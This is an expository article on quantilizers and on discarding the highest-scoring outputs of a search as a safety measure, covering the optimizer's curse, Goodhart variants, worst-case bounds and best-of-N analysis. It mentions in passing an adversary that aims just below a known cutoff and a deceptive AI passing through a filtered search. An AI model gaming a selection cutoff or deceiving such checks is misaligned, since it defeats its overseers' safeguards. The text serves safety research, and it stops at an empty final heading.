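# Discarding the highest-scoring outputs of a search as a safety measure

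## What it means to discard the top of a ranked list

Many automated systems work by search. They generate a large number of candidate outputs (answers to a question, plans for a robot, designs for a molecule), score each one, and use the highest-scoring one. The score nearly always stands in for something harder to measure, so a candidate at the top of the list may be unusually good, or its score may be much too high. Discarding the top of the list is a proposed safeguard against such errors. The system throws away the highest-scoring few percent and chooses from the candidates just below them.

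The proposal came up in discussion of an older design, the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the design in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent of some distribution of actions, rather than taking the highest-scoring one. The distribution might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. MIRI gives the example of a system designed to cure cancer. Raising the rate of some other fatal illness would lower the cancer rate and might score well, but hardly any human would try it, so a quantilizer is less likely than a score-maximizing system to pick it.

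A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of actions makes the most extreme action less likely, but it can still pick it. In May 2023, Alex Altair asked on the forum LessWrong why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end. The system could sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or it could always take the action at the 99th.

*Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, a short entry on the AI safety question-and-answer site AISafety.info, says that discarding the top outputs is likely a good idea but has no provable guarantee. A proof would probably need many extra assumptions about the scoring, the distribution of actions, or both, which the entry does not specify. The most important one is that dangerous outputs are more concentrated at the very top of the ranking than just below it.

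### The terms

The proxy score is the measurable number by which a system ranks its outputs. The true value is how good an output is by the standard that the designer cares about. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the relation between them as a sum,

U\*(a) = U(a) + I(a),

where U is the explicit reward that the designer wrote down, I is everything the designer wants but left out, and U\* is the performance that results. One of Carey's examples is a learning system that played the boat-racing game Coastrunners. It got its high score by circling on the spot and hitting the same boost again and again, and never completed the race. There U was large, and I, had anyone written it down, would have been a large negative number.

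A dangerous output is one that breaks the true safety criterion, whatever its score. A valid output meets that criterion and also does the task. (Plenty of outputs are neither: harmless and useless. Losing those costs nothing.)

The base distribution is the distribution candidates come from before any selection. For Carey it consists of human demonstrations; for a language model it would be the model's unfiltered answers. An output's percentile, u, is its rank in the base distribution by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The value curve, Q(u), is the average true value of the outputs at percentile u. If Q rises all the way to u = 1, the highest-scoring outputs are also the best on average. Trimming can raise the average true value only if Q turns down somewhere before u = 1.

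Best-of-N, the ordinary kind of search with no safeguard, draws N candidates from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With N = 100, the returned candidate is on average at about the 99th percentile. A quantilizer with parameter q picks at random from the top fraction q of candidates, in proportion to their probability under the base distribution. Carey points out that its two extremes are familiar strategies, imitating the base distribution at q = 1 and maximizing as q approaches zero.

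Trimming means discarding the top fraction δ of outputs by proxy score before choosing one. A trimmed quantilizer chooses only from outputs between percentiles 1 − q and 1 − δ. Altair's 90th-to-99th band is the case q = 0.10 and δ = 0.01.

### Three ways to drop the top

Sampling from a band keeps the quantilizer's randomness, so each run may return a different output. The average percentile in the 90-to-99 band is 94.5. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% guarantees that expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. It needs randomness for this because the guarantee depends on no single output becoming much more likely than it was before selection.

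Taking a fixed percentile gives up the protection of a random choice for a higher score. The system returns the output at u = 0.99, well above the middle of the band, and never anything higher. But if that output is dangerous, the system returns it on every run, whereas a random choice would return it only occasionally.

Both versions assume that the percentiles are known, but AISafety.info notes that evaluating every possible action is impractical. A working system would more likely draw n candidates, sort them by score, drop the best k and return the next one. This resembles a fixed percentile cutoff, but the cut falls in a different place in each batch. With n = 100 and k = 1, the returned candidate lies on average at the 98th percentile of the base distribution. In about a quarter of batches, though, at least two candidates come from the top 1%, so the system still returns one of them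 after dropping the best.

### Why a high score can mislead

Even when scoring errors average out to zero, the winner of a search is, on average, worth less than its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. An option comes first partly on merit and partly because its error happened to be positive, so picking the highest estimate also selects for positive errors. In the paper's simplest case, which the EA Forum entry on the subject reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is entirely error.

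The gap widens as the search gets longer. With 30 worthless options, the highest estimate averages about 2.0, and with 10,000 it averages about 3.9. The gap narrows when the options differ more in true value, and this pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results in a *Correction to* that article. A related effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost. *Winner’s Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) attributes inflated claims for data-driven policies to the same effect, using refugee matching as its case study.

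The curse does not by itself justify trimming. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, places the fault in the naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring, not in the decisions themselves. If three options are all worthless, the runner-up is worth exactly as much as the winner. If the options do differ, and the errors are normal and of the same size for all of them, the winner is still the best bet, though a less good one than it looked. Smith and Winkler's remedy is likewise to correct the estimates. They use Bayesian methods, which in the simple case pull every score towards the average and leave the order unchanged.

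A higher score can mean a lower expected true value when some outputs' scores have larger errors than others. *AISC team report*, written by a group at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, describes a simulation that mixes "safe" actions, whose proxy scores track their true values, with "unsafe" ones, whose scores do not. In the mixture, expected true value falls at the most extreme proxy scores. A rough calculation shows how overrepresented dangerous outputs can be at the top of the list. If 0.2% of outputs are dangerous, and all scores are normally distributed around the same mean but the dangerous outputs' scores have twice the standard deviation, about 12% of the dangerous outputs land in the top 1%, twelve times their proportional share.

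This kind of problem is known more broadly as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its basic set-up, a regulator cannot see the goal G and so permits only states whose metric M reaches some threshold c. Trimming adds an upper limit on M, and whether that limit helps depends heavily on the mechanism.

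*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse in other words. The metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for M selects for noise too. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian correction deals with it. Take a goal and a noise term that are independent, normal and equally variable. An output that scores ten points above average is then, in expectation, five points better than average, and one that scores twenty is ten points better. A ceiling here throws away the best outputs. (That depends on the noise being light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare fast. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, metric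 and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.)

Trimming fits *extremal* Goodhart best. In this case, the relation between metric and goal holds over the ordinary range and breaks beyond it, either because someone fitted too simple a model to ordinary data or because different processes operate at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. In their simplest model, the goal equals M + x when the metric M is at or below some value a, and M + y when M is above it. If y is a large negative number and the ceiling is exactly at a, trimming removes all the bad outputs and nothing else. A ceiling above a leaves some bad outputs in, while one below a also discards good outputs. *Embedded Agency* warns that this change is harder to anticipate than regressional error because it is sharp.

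*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone breaks a metric's link to the goal by acting on the metric or on something connected with it. A teacher who alters grades, for example, raises the measure of learning without teaching anyone anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to reward models, which learn to score other models' outputs, usually from human preferences. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. A ceiling seems unlikely to help, because answers at the 95th percentile would also owe their rank to length, though slightly less so.

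*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an unrelated quantity X, and an agent who knows this selects for states where its own goal multiplied by X is high. This selection doesn't raise the agent's goal across all states, but when the regulator keeps only the states with a high metric, X is mostly high among them, and so the agent's goal tends to be high too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak for such strategies and warned that its results might not hold for models capable of them. Discarding the top outputs looks weak against an adversary who knows the cutoff, since the adversary can aim just below it.

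### Counting what a cut removes and what it costs

How well a cut works depends on the share of the dangerous outputs it removes and the number of valid outputs it loses. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous and the rest are valid. When all of them are ranked by proxy score, 12 of the dangerous outputs are in the top 100, three are in the next 900, and five are further down, where the system never chooses an output.

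A random pick from the top 1,000 is dangerous 15 times in 1,000, or 1.5% of the time. Discarding the top 100 and picking from the remaining 900 lowers this to 3 in 900, or 0.33%. The cut removes 80% of the dangerous outputs in the top 1,000. It also removes the 88 highest-scoring valid outputs, about 9% of the valid outputs in the top 1,000. If the score is a useful guide to quality, these include some of the best. The result is still less safe than a random draw from the full 10,000, which is dangerous only 0.2% of the time.

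If the 20 dangerous outputs are instead spread evenly over the ranking, one in every 500, the top 1,000 contains two of them, and a random pick is dangerous 0.2% of the time both before and after the cut. Trimming discards the same 100 outputs, nearly all of them valid, without reducing the risk. If the dangerous outputs lie just below the cut, trimming raises the risk, because it removes only safe alternatives.

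| Where the dangerous outputs lie | In the top 100 | In the next 900 | Dangerous picks before the cut | Dangerous picks after the cut | Valid outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at the very top | 12 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.33% | 88 |
| Spread evenly (averages) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.8 |
| Just under the cut | 0 | 15 | 1.5% | 1.67% | 100 |

When an output is chosen at random within a band, trimming lowers the risk if and only if dangerous outputs make up a larger share of the discarded slice than of the remaining slice. These shares are 12% and 0.33% in the first row and equal in the second.

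The other versions of the measure do worse, or at least less predictably, on the same list. A system that always returns the output ranked 101st is either safe on every run or dangerous on every run. If the dangerous outputs in the first row are mixed evenly within each slice, best-of-100 returns a dangerous output nearly 8% of the time. The version that works with draws drops the winner and returns the runner-up, which lowers the rate to about 3.4%. That is still ten times the 0.33% of the clean cut, because the runner-up often comes from the top 100.

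Trimming is for a designer who sees only the proxy scores and needs some other reason to think that the top 100 outputs include more than their share of the 20 dangerous ones. A designer who could recognise every dangerous output would delete those 20 and keep the rest.

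## Worst-case guarantees and why they keep the top

In *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, which MIRI announced in 2015, Jessica Taylor proved a limit on the expected harm from a quantilizer that holds wherever in the ranking the harm lies. The theorem applies to a designer who doesn't know where that is, and so has no reason to suspect the top 1% more than the 9% below it. Under Taylor's assumptions, discarding the top 1% makes the guarantee slightly weaker.

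### The bound and its proof

Let P(a) be the probability of output a under the base distribution, and let c(a) be its cost, meaning any harm that the proxy score leaves out. The designer doesn't have to know the cost function, which can be anything that is never negative. If C is the average cost under the base distribution, a q-quantilizer's average cost is at most C/q. This gives the factor of ten for the top 10% and, as MIRI spells out, a factor of 100 for the top 1%.

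The proof is short. Carey gives a more general version, of which this is the simplest case.

1. A q-quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of outputs. Their base probabilities add up to q, so it divides each one by q to make the total 1. Each output it keeps now has probability Q(a) = P(a)/q, and every other output has probability zero. (An output that straddles the boundary gets something in between.) So Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q.
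2. The average cost under the quantilizer is Σ Q(a)c(a). Since no cost is negative, putting the larger number P(a)/q in place of Q(a) can't lower the sum.
3. The sum is then (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a), which is C/q.

In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 outputs were dangerous. If a dangerous output costs 1 and any other costs 0, then C is 0.2%, and a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% returns a dangerous output at most 2% of the time. The actual figure was 1.5%, because only 15 of the 20 dangerous outputs were in the top 1,000. It would have been 2% if all 20 had been there.

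### Why no other rule with this bound scores higher

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected proxy score of any rule with the same guarantee. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, considers this the important part of the work. In his comment on *Explained simply*, an introductory post about quantilizers, he says roughly that if all you know about the cost is that its expected value is bounded under the base policy, you can't do better than quantilize.

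Suppose a selection rule S has an average cost of at most C/q for every possible cost function. The bound must then hold for a cost function that is zero except at one output a, in which case it reduces to S(a) ≤ P(a)/q. This applies to every output, so the guarantee caps the probability that the rule can give any single output.

The way to get the highest average score under these caps is to give the highest-scoring output as much probability as its cap allows, then do the same for the next one down, until the total reaches 1. That happens when the outputs included have a combined base probability of q, so the result is a q-quantilizer. Any rule that leaves some of the top outputs below their caps puts that probability on lower-scoring outputs instead.

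*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives quantilizers in another way. It considers an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for diverging from the base distribution. If the penalty depends on the largest ratio between an output's new and base probabilities, the best choice is a quantilizer. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of that ratio, the best choice multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. In both cases a higher-scoring output never gets a smaller multiplier than a lower-scoring one, so a penalty on distance alone gives no reason to discard the highest-scoring outputs.

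### What trimming does to the bound

A trimmed quantilizer samples only from outputs between percentiles 1 − q and 1 − δ. These have a combined base probability of q − δ, so the rule divides their base probabilities by q − δ instead of q. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the average cost is at most C/(q − δ). For q = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, the bound rises from 10C to about 11.1C.

The bound gets worse because the dangerous outputs might all be in the band that the designer keeps. If all 20 dangerous outputs in the example ranked between 101st and 1,000th, a random pick from the top 1,000 would be dangerous 2% of the time, and a random pick from the kept band would be dangerous 2.2% of the time.

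Trimming also lowers the average score. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile averages 1.65. Sampling from the top 9% gives the same factor of 11.1 as sampling from that band, but averages 1.80. Keeping the factor at 10 while discarding the top 1% means sampling from the 89th to the 99th percentile, which averages 1.61.

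### Knowing where the cost lies

Suppose the designer does know something about the location of the harm, namely that a share s of the expected cost comes from the top δ of outputs. Trimming removes that part. The remaining cost is (1 − s)C, and in the worst case all of it lies in the band that is left, so the average cost after trimming is at most

(1 − s)C/(q − δ).

Without trimming, the bound is still C/q, since all the cost outside the top δ could lie just below that cutoff. Trimming gives the better bound when (1 − s)/(q − δ) < 1/q, which simplifies to s > δ/q. For q = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, the top 1% must account for more than 10% of the expected cost, over ten times its proportional share.

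| Top slice discarded (δ) | Band kept, in percentiles | Worst-case factor if s is unknown | Share of cost that must lie in the discarded slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90–100 | 10 | – |
| 0.1% | 90–99.9 | 10.1 | 1% |
| 1% | 90–99 | 11.1 | 10% |
| 5% | 90–95 | 20 | 50% |
| 9% | 90–91 | 100 | 90% |

In the earlier example, 12 of the 20 dangerous outputs were in the top 100, so s was 60%. A designer who knew this, but nothing else about the other eight, could guarantee a rate of at most 8 in 900, or 0.89%, by trimming, compared with 2% without trimming.

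The 10% threshold somewhat favors trimming, though, because it ignores the lost score. A designer willing to accept that loss could instead sample from a wider top slice. With normally distributed scores, the top 12.3% has a worst-case factor of 8.1 and the same average score as the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile. Trimming beats this wider slice only if s is above about 27%.

These results concern guarantees, and the actual risk can behave quite differently. In the earlier calculation where the dangerous outputs' scores had twice the usual standard deviation, about 12% of them landed in the top 1%. If a designer knows only that figure, trimming lowers the worst-case factor from 10 to 9.8, which is hardly worth the trouble. But the actual rate of dangerous picks falls from 2.6 times the base rate to 1.5 times, because most of the other dangerous outputs rank too low for the system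 to pick them.

### Gillen's construction

A designer may have no direct estimate of s. In 2023, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen worked out what to do using the proxy's reliability on ordinary outputs, which is easier to measure.

For each output, Gillen's proxy gives a probability distribution over the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distribution is wider when the proxy predicts the value less precisely. To test the proxy, the designer draws outputs from the base distribution, finds their true values, and records the surprise of each one, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density the proxy gave to the true value. The designer then averages the surprise over outputs not used in training and adds a statistical margin to get a number B. With high probability, the average surprise over the whole base distribution is at most B.

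Gillen then treats surprise as the cost in Taylor's theorem, after adding a constant so that it can't be negative. If a selection rule makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before, the average of this shifted surprise rises by a factor of at most 1/q. That bound rules out many possible versions of the true values. For each selection rule, Gillen finds the remaining version with the lowest average true value, then picks the rule for which this lowest average is highest. Selecting harder raises the proxy score but rules out fewer versions, so the calculation determines how hard to select, without anyone choosing q by hand.

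The best rule is often an ordinary quantilizer. It always is if the designer's knowledge takes the simpler form of a limit on the average absolute gap between proxy and true value. With the surprise measure, however, the best rule sometimes discards the highest-scoring outputs.

The difference comes from how each measure weights a shortfall. Suppose an output is worth 0.3 less than its estimate. The average gap counts this as 0.3 whatever the output's rank. Surprise counts it heavily if the proxy's distribution was narrow and very little if it was wide. So when surprise is the measure, the worst case that fits the measurements puts large losses on the outputs with the widest distributions. If those are also the highest-scoring outputs, their guaranteed value can be lower than that of lower-scoring outputs.

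Suppose an output at the 95th percentile has an estimated value of 0.80 and could plausibly be worth as little as 0.75, while one at the 99.9th percentile has an estimate of 0.90 but could plausibly be worth only 0.50. The second output ranks higher by estimate but well below the first by lowest plausible value. In general, the lowest plausible value starts to fall where the plausible error grows faster with rank than the estimate does, and it makes sense to discard outputs from about that rank upwards. Gillen's rule behaves much like a quantilizer that ranks outputs by their lowest plausible value, except that these values depend on how hard the rule selects.

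This justifies trimming, but so far only on toy data. Gillen made up both the value distributions and B, which he set more than ten times higher than the true average loss because theoretical bounds of this kind tend to be loose. (One that he cites puts the error of a handwritten-digit classifier at about 16%, when the estimated true figure is 1.8%.) A real system would need a proxy whose distributions widen in the right places. Gillen thinks a system could learn this more easily than it could learn human values, since a rule as simple as "be less certain the further an output is from the training data" might be enough. He may be right, but measuring B does little to check this. Only about ten of 1,000 test outputs drawn from the base distribution come from the top 1%, so the average is weak evidence about the region where the cut would go.

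### Why a fixed percentile has no guarantee

Altair also suggested always taking the action at the 99th percentile. In the worst case, this is far riskier than sampling from a band. If the base distribution contains a million equally likely outputs, a rule that always returns one of them makes that output a million times more likely, so the factor in the bound is a million. With a continuous range of outputs, there is no bound. Carey points out that the same is true of any method that settles on a single output, including one that maximizes a weighted mix of the proxy score and similarity to human behaviour.

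*Embedded Agency* illustrates the value of randomness with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Picking at random from a large heap is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any of the apples.

The more practical version of trimming, which draws a batch and drops the best few, still has a worst-case guarantee because the batch is random. Returning the best of 100 draws makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it was in a single draw. Returning the runner-up lowers this factor to about 37, because the choice is spread more evenly over the top few percent. But a plain quantilizer with the same factor would give higher-scoring outputs on average. It would sample from the top 2.7%, and its average percentile would be 98.6, compared with 98.0 for the runner-up.

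In the thread under Altair's question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Gillen explains the worst-case assumption as a simplified model of an optimizer that maximizes true value plus error, but he isn't very happy with that explanation. He writes that, intuitively, the 99th-percentile action should be fine under slightly different assumptions, for example if the designer knows how the errors are distributed and can calculate the best percentile directly.

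### What the proxy's error may look like

Taylor's theorem relies heavily on a non-negativity assumption. Carey works out what happens without it, using the hidden term I from U\* = U + I, which is positive when an output is better than its proxy score suggests and negative when it is worse. He assumes throughout that the average of I under the base distribution is at least −h, so ordinary outputs have an average hidden loss of no more than h. His forum post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

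Taylor's case is the one where hidden losses can be of any size but there are no hidden benefits. Carey extends it to hidden benefits of up to some amount b per output. The average true value under a q-quantilizer is then at least its average proxy score minus

h/q + b(1 − q)/q.

The second term accounts for hidden benefits, which can mask harm. If everything outside the top 10% is a little better than it looks, the base distribution's average can seem fine while the top 10% is much worse than it looks. With h = 1 and q = 0.10, the shortfall is at most 10 points if there are no hidden benefits and at most 19 if each output can have up to one point of hidden benefit. Trimming the top 1% raises these limits to 11.1 and 21.2.

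If losses have a limit and benefits don't, quantilizing is no longer the best policy. The designer can maximize the proxy score and risk the largest possible hidden loss, or imitate the base distribution and lose at most h on average. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. Trimming makes little sense here, because it gives up score without reducing the largest possible loss.

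If hidden losses and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, exact imitation of the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee. Any other rule makes at least one output more likely than it is under the base distribution and at least one less likely. If the first has a large hidden loss and the second has a hidden benefit that offsets it under the base distribution, the base average does not change, but the rule's average can be arbitrarily low.

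*When to use quantilization* considers this last case the apt model for a fully general, autonomous task, since even ordinary human actions can have large and complicated effects later on. Taylor's assumption might suit narrower tasks. It would have to be enough to do somewhat better than a human, and the human would have to convey everything important through either the score or the demonstrations. The system also mustn't make rare, very large benefits any rarer. Carey left it open whether any really important task meets these conditions. (In his own experiments, quantilizers beat score-maximizing agents even in two environments where the theory promised nothing.)

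### Objections

Chan doubts that moving down the ranking helps much. When a reader suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top 10%, he replied that he would expect bad actions there too in most cases. He is right about the guarantee, at least for a designer with no further knowledge. Both bands are 10% wide, so both have a worst-case factor of ten, and the lower one has worse scores. But trimming can still help when the lower band contains a few bad outputs. In the example with s = 60%, the worst-case factor falls from 10 to 4.4 even though eight dangerous outputs might still lie in the band. The objection is decisive when outputs score highly by being harmful. Outputs at the 95th percentile are then harmful for the same reason as those at the 99.9th, and the designer needs a different proxy.

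According to an answer in the thread under Altair's question, trimming is fine if most of the disastrous risk comes from edge cases around the 99.99th percentile and an action at the 99th is good enough for the job. That might be true of stacking blocks, but it is less plausible for curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. Those tasks require the system to do something very unlikely under the base distribution, so it can't also be restricted to likely actions.

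Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object in *Embedded Agency* that quantilizing gives its user a parameter to adjust. The user chooses an acceptable level of expected overestimation, r, and divides the base distribution's average error by r to get q. Raising r seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. They also ask how anyone would estimate the average error or find a trustworthy base distribution.

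Carey's formula shows that sampling from a smaller top fraction can raise the average proxy score while lowering the guaranteed true value. Suppose scores are normally distributed, there are no hidden benefits, and the average hidden loss in the base distribution is a tenth of a standard deviation. Sampling from the top 20% gives an average proxy score of 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and a guaranteed true value of 0.90. Narrowing to the top 10% raises the score to 1.75 but lowers the guarantee to 0.75, and narrowing to the top 1% raises the score to 2.67 but lowers the guarantee to −7.3. Someone watching only the scores would see steady progress. The best guarantee in this example comes from sampling about the top fifth, but finding that setting requires an estimate of the hidden loss, which is one of the things Demski and Garrabrant ask for.

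Gillen's method derives the amount of selection from measured reliability, which he hopes will make people less inclined to tamper with it. He admits that they will still be tempted to bypass the resulting limit on capabilities. Trimming adds a second parameter, δ, that people will be tempted to change, because reducing it lets higher-scoring outputs back in.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, makes a further objection, that quantilizing adds little to the model underneath. The post notes that nobody can write down a trusted base distribution explicitly, so the natural substitute is a generative model trained on human behaviour and prompted to describe how a good person would do the task. Sampling from it once gives roughly what such a person would do, which is fairly safe but not very powerful. Sampling many times and keeping the best result is more powerful, but it also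 favours answers that are unlikely under the model, which might include the work of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. On this view, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the plain model to the extent that it is more capable.

It also takes a lot of computation. Finding one output in the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws and narrows the choice by log₂(1/q) bits, so ten draws narrow it by 3.3 bits and 1,000 draws by only 10. According to the post, a bigger model with longer training would probably be a better use of the computation. Training a model to quantilize directly might avoid the repeated draws, but a proponent of risk-averse AI, replying to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

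A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems built without a generative model, not to make generative models safer. The commenter limited this to cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. This seems right, and it fits Taylor's theorem, which compares a quantilizer with its base distribution but doesn't show that the quantilizer is safer. Carey's theorem requires a lower limit on each action's hidden cost, not an upper limit as another comment there says. A single output can have an arbitrarily high cost, provided the average over the base distribution stays small.

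The first commenter worries more about training distributions that are unsafe to begin with, and a worst-case factor doesn't help with that. If 10% of a model's unfiltered answers are dangerous, a factor of ten allows every answer from the quantilizer to be dangerous.

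## When the highest scores stop being the best

A worst-case guarantee has to allow for harm anywhere in the ranking. A designer who knows how the scoring errors arise can instead calculate the value curve Q(u) and check whether average true value still rises toward the highest scores.

### When trimming raises the average

Let A be the mean of Q over the whole top fraction q, D its mean over the top δ that trimming discards, and K its mean over the band that remains. The top q consists of these two parts, so

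qA = δD + (q − δ)K,

which rearranges to

K − A = δ(A − D)/(q − δ).

Trimming raises the average true value if and only if D, the average for the discarded top fraction δ, is below A, the average for the whole top fraction q. For q = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, the gain is a ninth of the gap between A and D. If the top 1% averages 0.9 points less than the top 10% as a whole, discarding it raises the average by 0.1 points.

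A downturn in Q at the highest scores isn't enough for trimming to raise the average. Suppose Q climbs steadily from 0.5 at the 90th percentile to 0.9 at the 99th, then falls to 0.8 at the very top. The top 1% averages 0.85 and the top 10% about 0.72, so discarding the top 1% lowers the average to 0.70.

A designer can use the same reasoning to decide how many of the top-scoring outputs to discard. Discarding one more thin slice helps as long as its outputs are worth less on average than those that would remain. If Q has a single peak inside the band, the best cutoff is therefore past the peak and keeps some outputs from the declining part of Q.

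A designer who cares only about safety can give safe outputs a value of 1 and dangerous ones 0. Q is then the share of outputs at each percentile that are safe, and the condition reduces to the earlier comparison of dangerous shares.

### What best-of-N reveals about the curve

Best-of-N also averages Q, but with weights that pile up near u = 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on a standard identity. The winner of N draws lies at or below percentile u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the winner's density, N·u^(N−1), so the average true value of best-of-N is

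V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. At N = 64, the weight above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. A fault that affects only the top 1% of outputs can therefore decide nearly half of what a best-of-64 system returns, while hardly moving any average over ordinary outputs.

The gain from one more draw has a similar form:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new draw matters only if it outscores the current winner, and it then changes the result by the difference in Q between their two percentiles. The expected change from adding a draw to N weights the slope of Q most heavily around u = N/(N+1). Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't have more turning points than Q. If best-of-N gets worse as N grows, Q must fall somewhere.

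There is also a direct link to the version of trimming that draws a batch and drops the winner. Remove one of the N draws at random. With probability 1/N it was the winner and the runner-up takes its place; otherwise the winner stays. Either way, what remains is the best of N − 1 draws. Writing R(N) for the runner-up's average true value, this gives

R(N) − V(N) = N · (V(N−1) − V(N)).

Returning the runner-up instead of the top scorer among N samples improves the average true value exactly when best-of-N has a lower average true value than best-of-(N − 1), and the gain is N times that difference. A designer who has measured both averages can therefore tell whether to return the runner-up.

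These measurements cover only the part of the ranking that the draws reach. Gui and colleagues show that if two value curves agree below percentile 1 − δ, their best-of-N averages differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the range of possible values. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this limit is about 6% at N = 64, so a best-of-N average that is still rising at 64 draws is weak evidence about the top 0.1%.

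### Errors unrelated to true value

In the simplest model, the score is the true value plus an independent error. Whether Q decreases at high scores then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of all outputs are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and one of them scores 10. Either it is worth 1 and its error is 9, or it is worth 0 and its error is 10. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the output is almost certainly worth 1. If they follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which falls off exponentially on both sides, the ratio is 2.7, and it is the same at any other high score. With a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, the ratio is 1.5 and shrinks towards 1 as the score rises. An error of 100 is barely less likely than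 an error of 99, so a very high score carries almost no information about true value.

| Score | Chance the output is worth 1, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for true values with an upper limit. Under Gaussian error, Q rises to that limit. Under Laplace error, it levels off between the average of the base distribution and the limit. Under Student-t, Pareto or log-normal error, it comes back down to that average. Q never falls, whatever the distribution of true values, if the error is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Otherwise, Q falls somewhere for at least one two-valued goal.

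The first half of that result matters for safety because it holds however a designer weighs harm. If dangerous outputs are those with the lowest true value, and the errors are independent and log-concave, the share of dangerous outputs falls steadily as the score rises. Treating the harm as a thousand times worse doesn't change the ranking, so discarding the highest-scoring outputs still removes the safest ones.

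An earlier result applies to true values without an upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an agent that picks at random among all outputs above some threshold score, which amounts to a quantilizer. As the threshold rises, the average true value grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average returns to that of the base distribution, so all the selection achieves nothing. (Their own samples of scores from open reward models looked light-tailed.)

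Ordinary errors can produce heavy tails. Suppose each output's error is normally distributed, but some outputs are harder to judge than others, so the standard deviation of the error varies between outputs and follows an exponential distribution. The probability of a large error then falls more slowly with its size than in any Laplace distribution, so Q eventually returns to the average.

The decline in performance may appear only in a long search. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 draws, using Student-t errors and true values that were equally likely anywhere in a fixed range. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, where the tails are heaviest, performance peaked and then declined at every level of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, performance was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts an eventual decline there too. Performance returns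 to the average much more slowly when the tails are lighter, so the peak lay beyond 512 draws.

In the table's example with Student-t error, 73% of the top 10% of outputs are worth 1, compared with 64% of the top 1%. Trimming satisfies the condition, but it only raises the share to 74%. The gain is small because, under independent error, a higher true value raises an output's chance of clearing a given score, so the outputs above any threshold are at least as good on average as a random draw. Heavy tails can erase the benefit of selecting by score, but they can't concentrate dangerous outputs at the top of the ranking. The top 1% can contain several times its proportional share of dangerous outputs only if the errors are distributed differently for those outputs.

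### Errors that depend on true value

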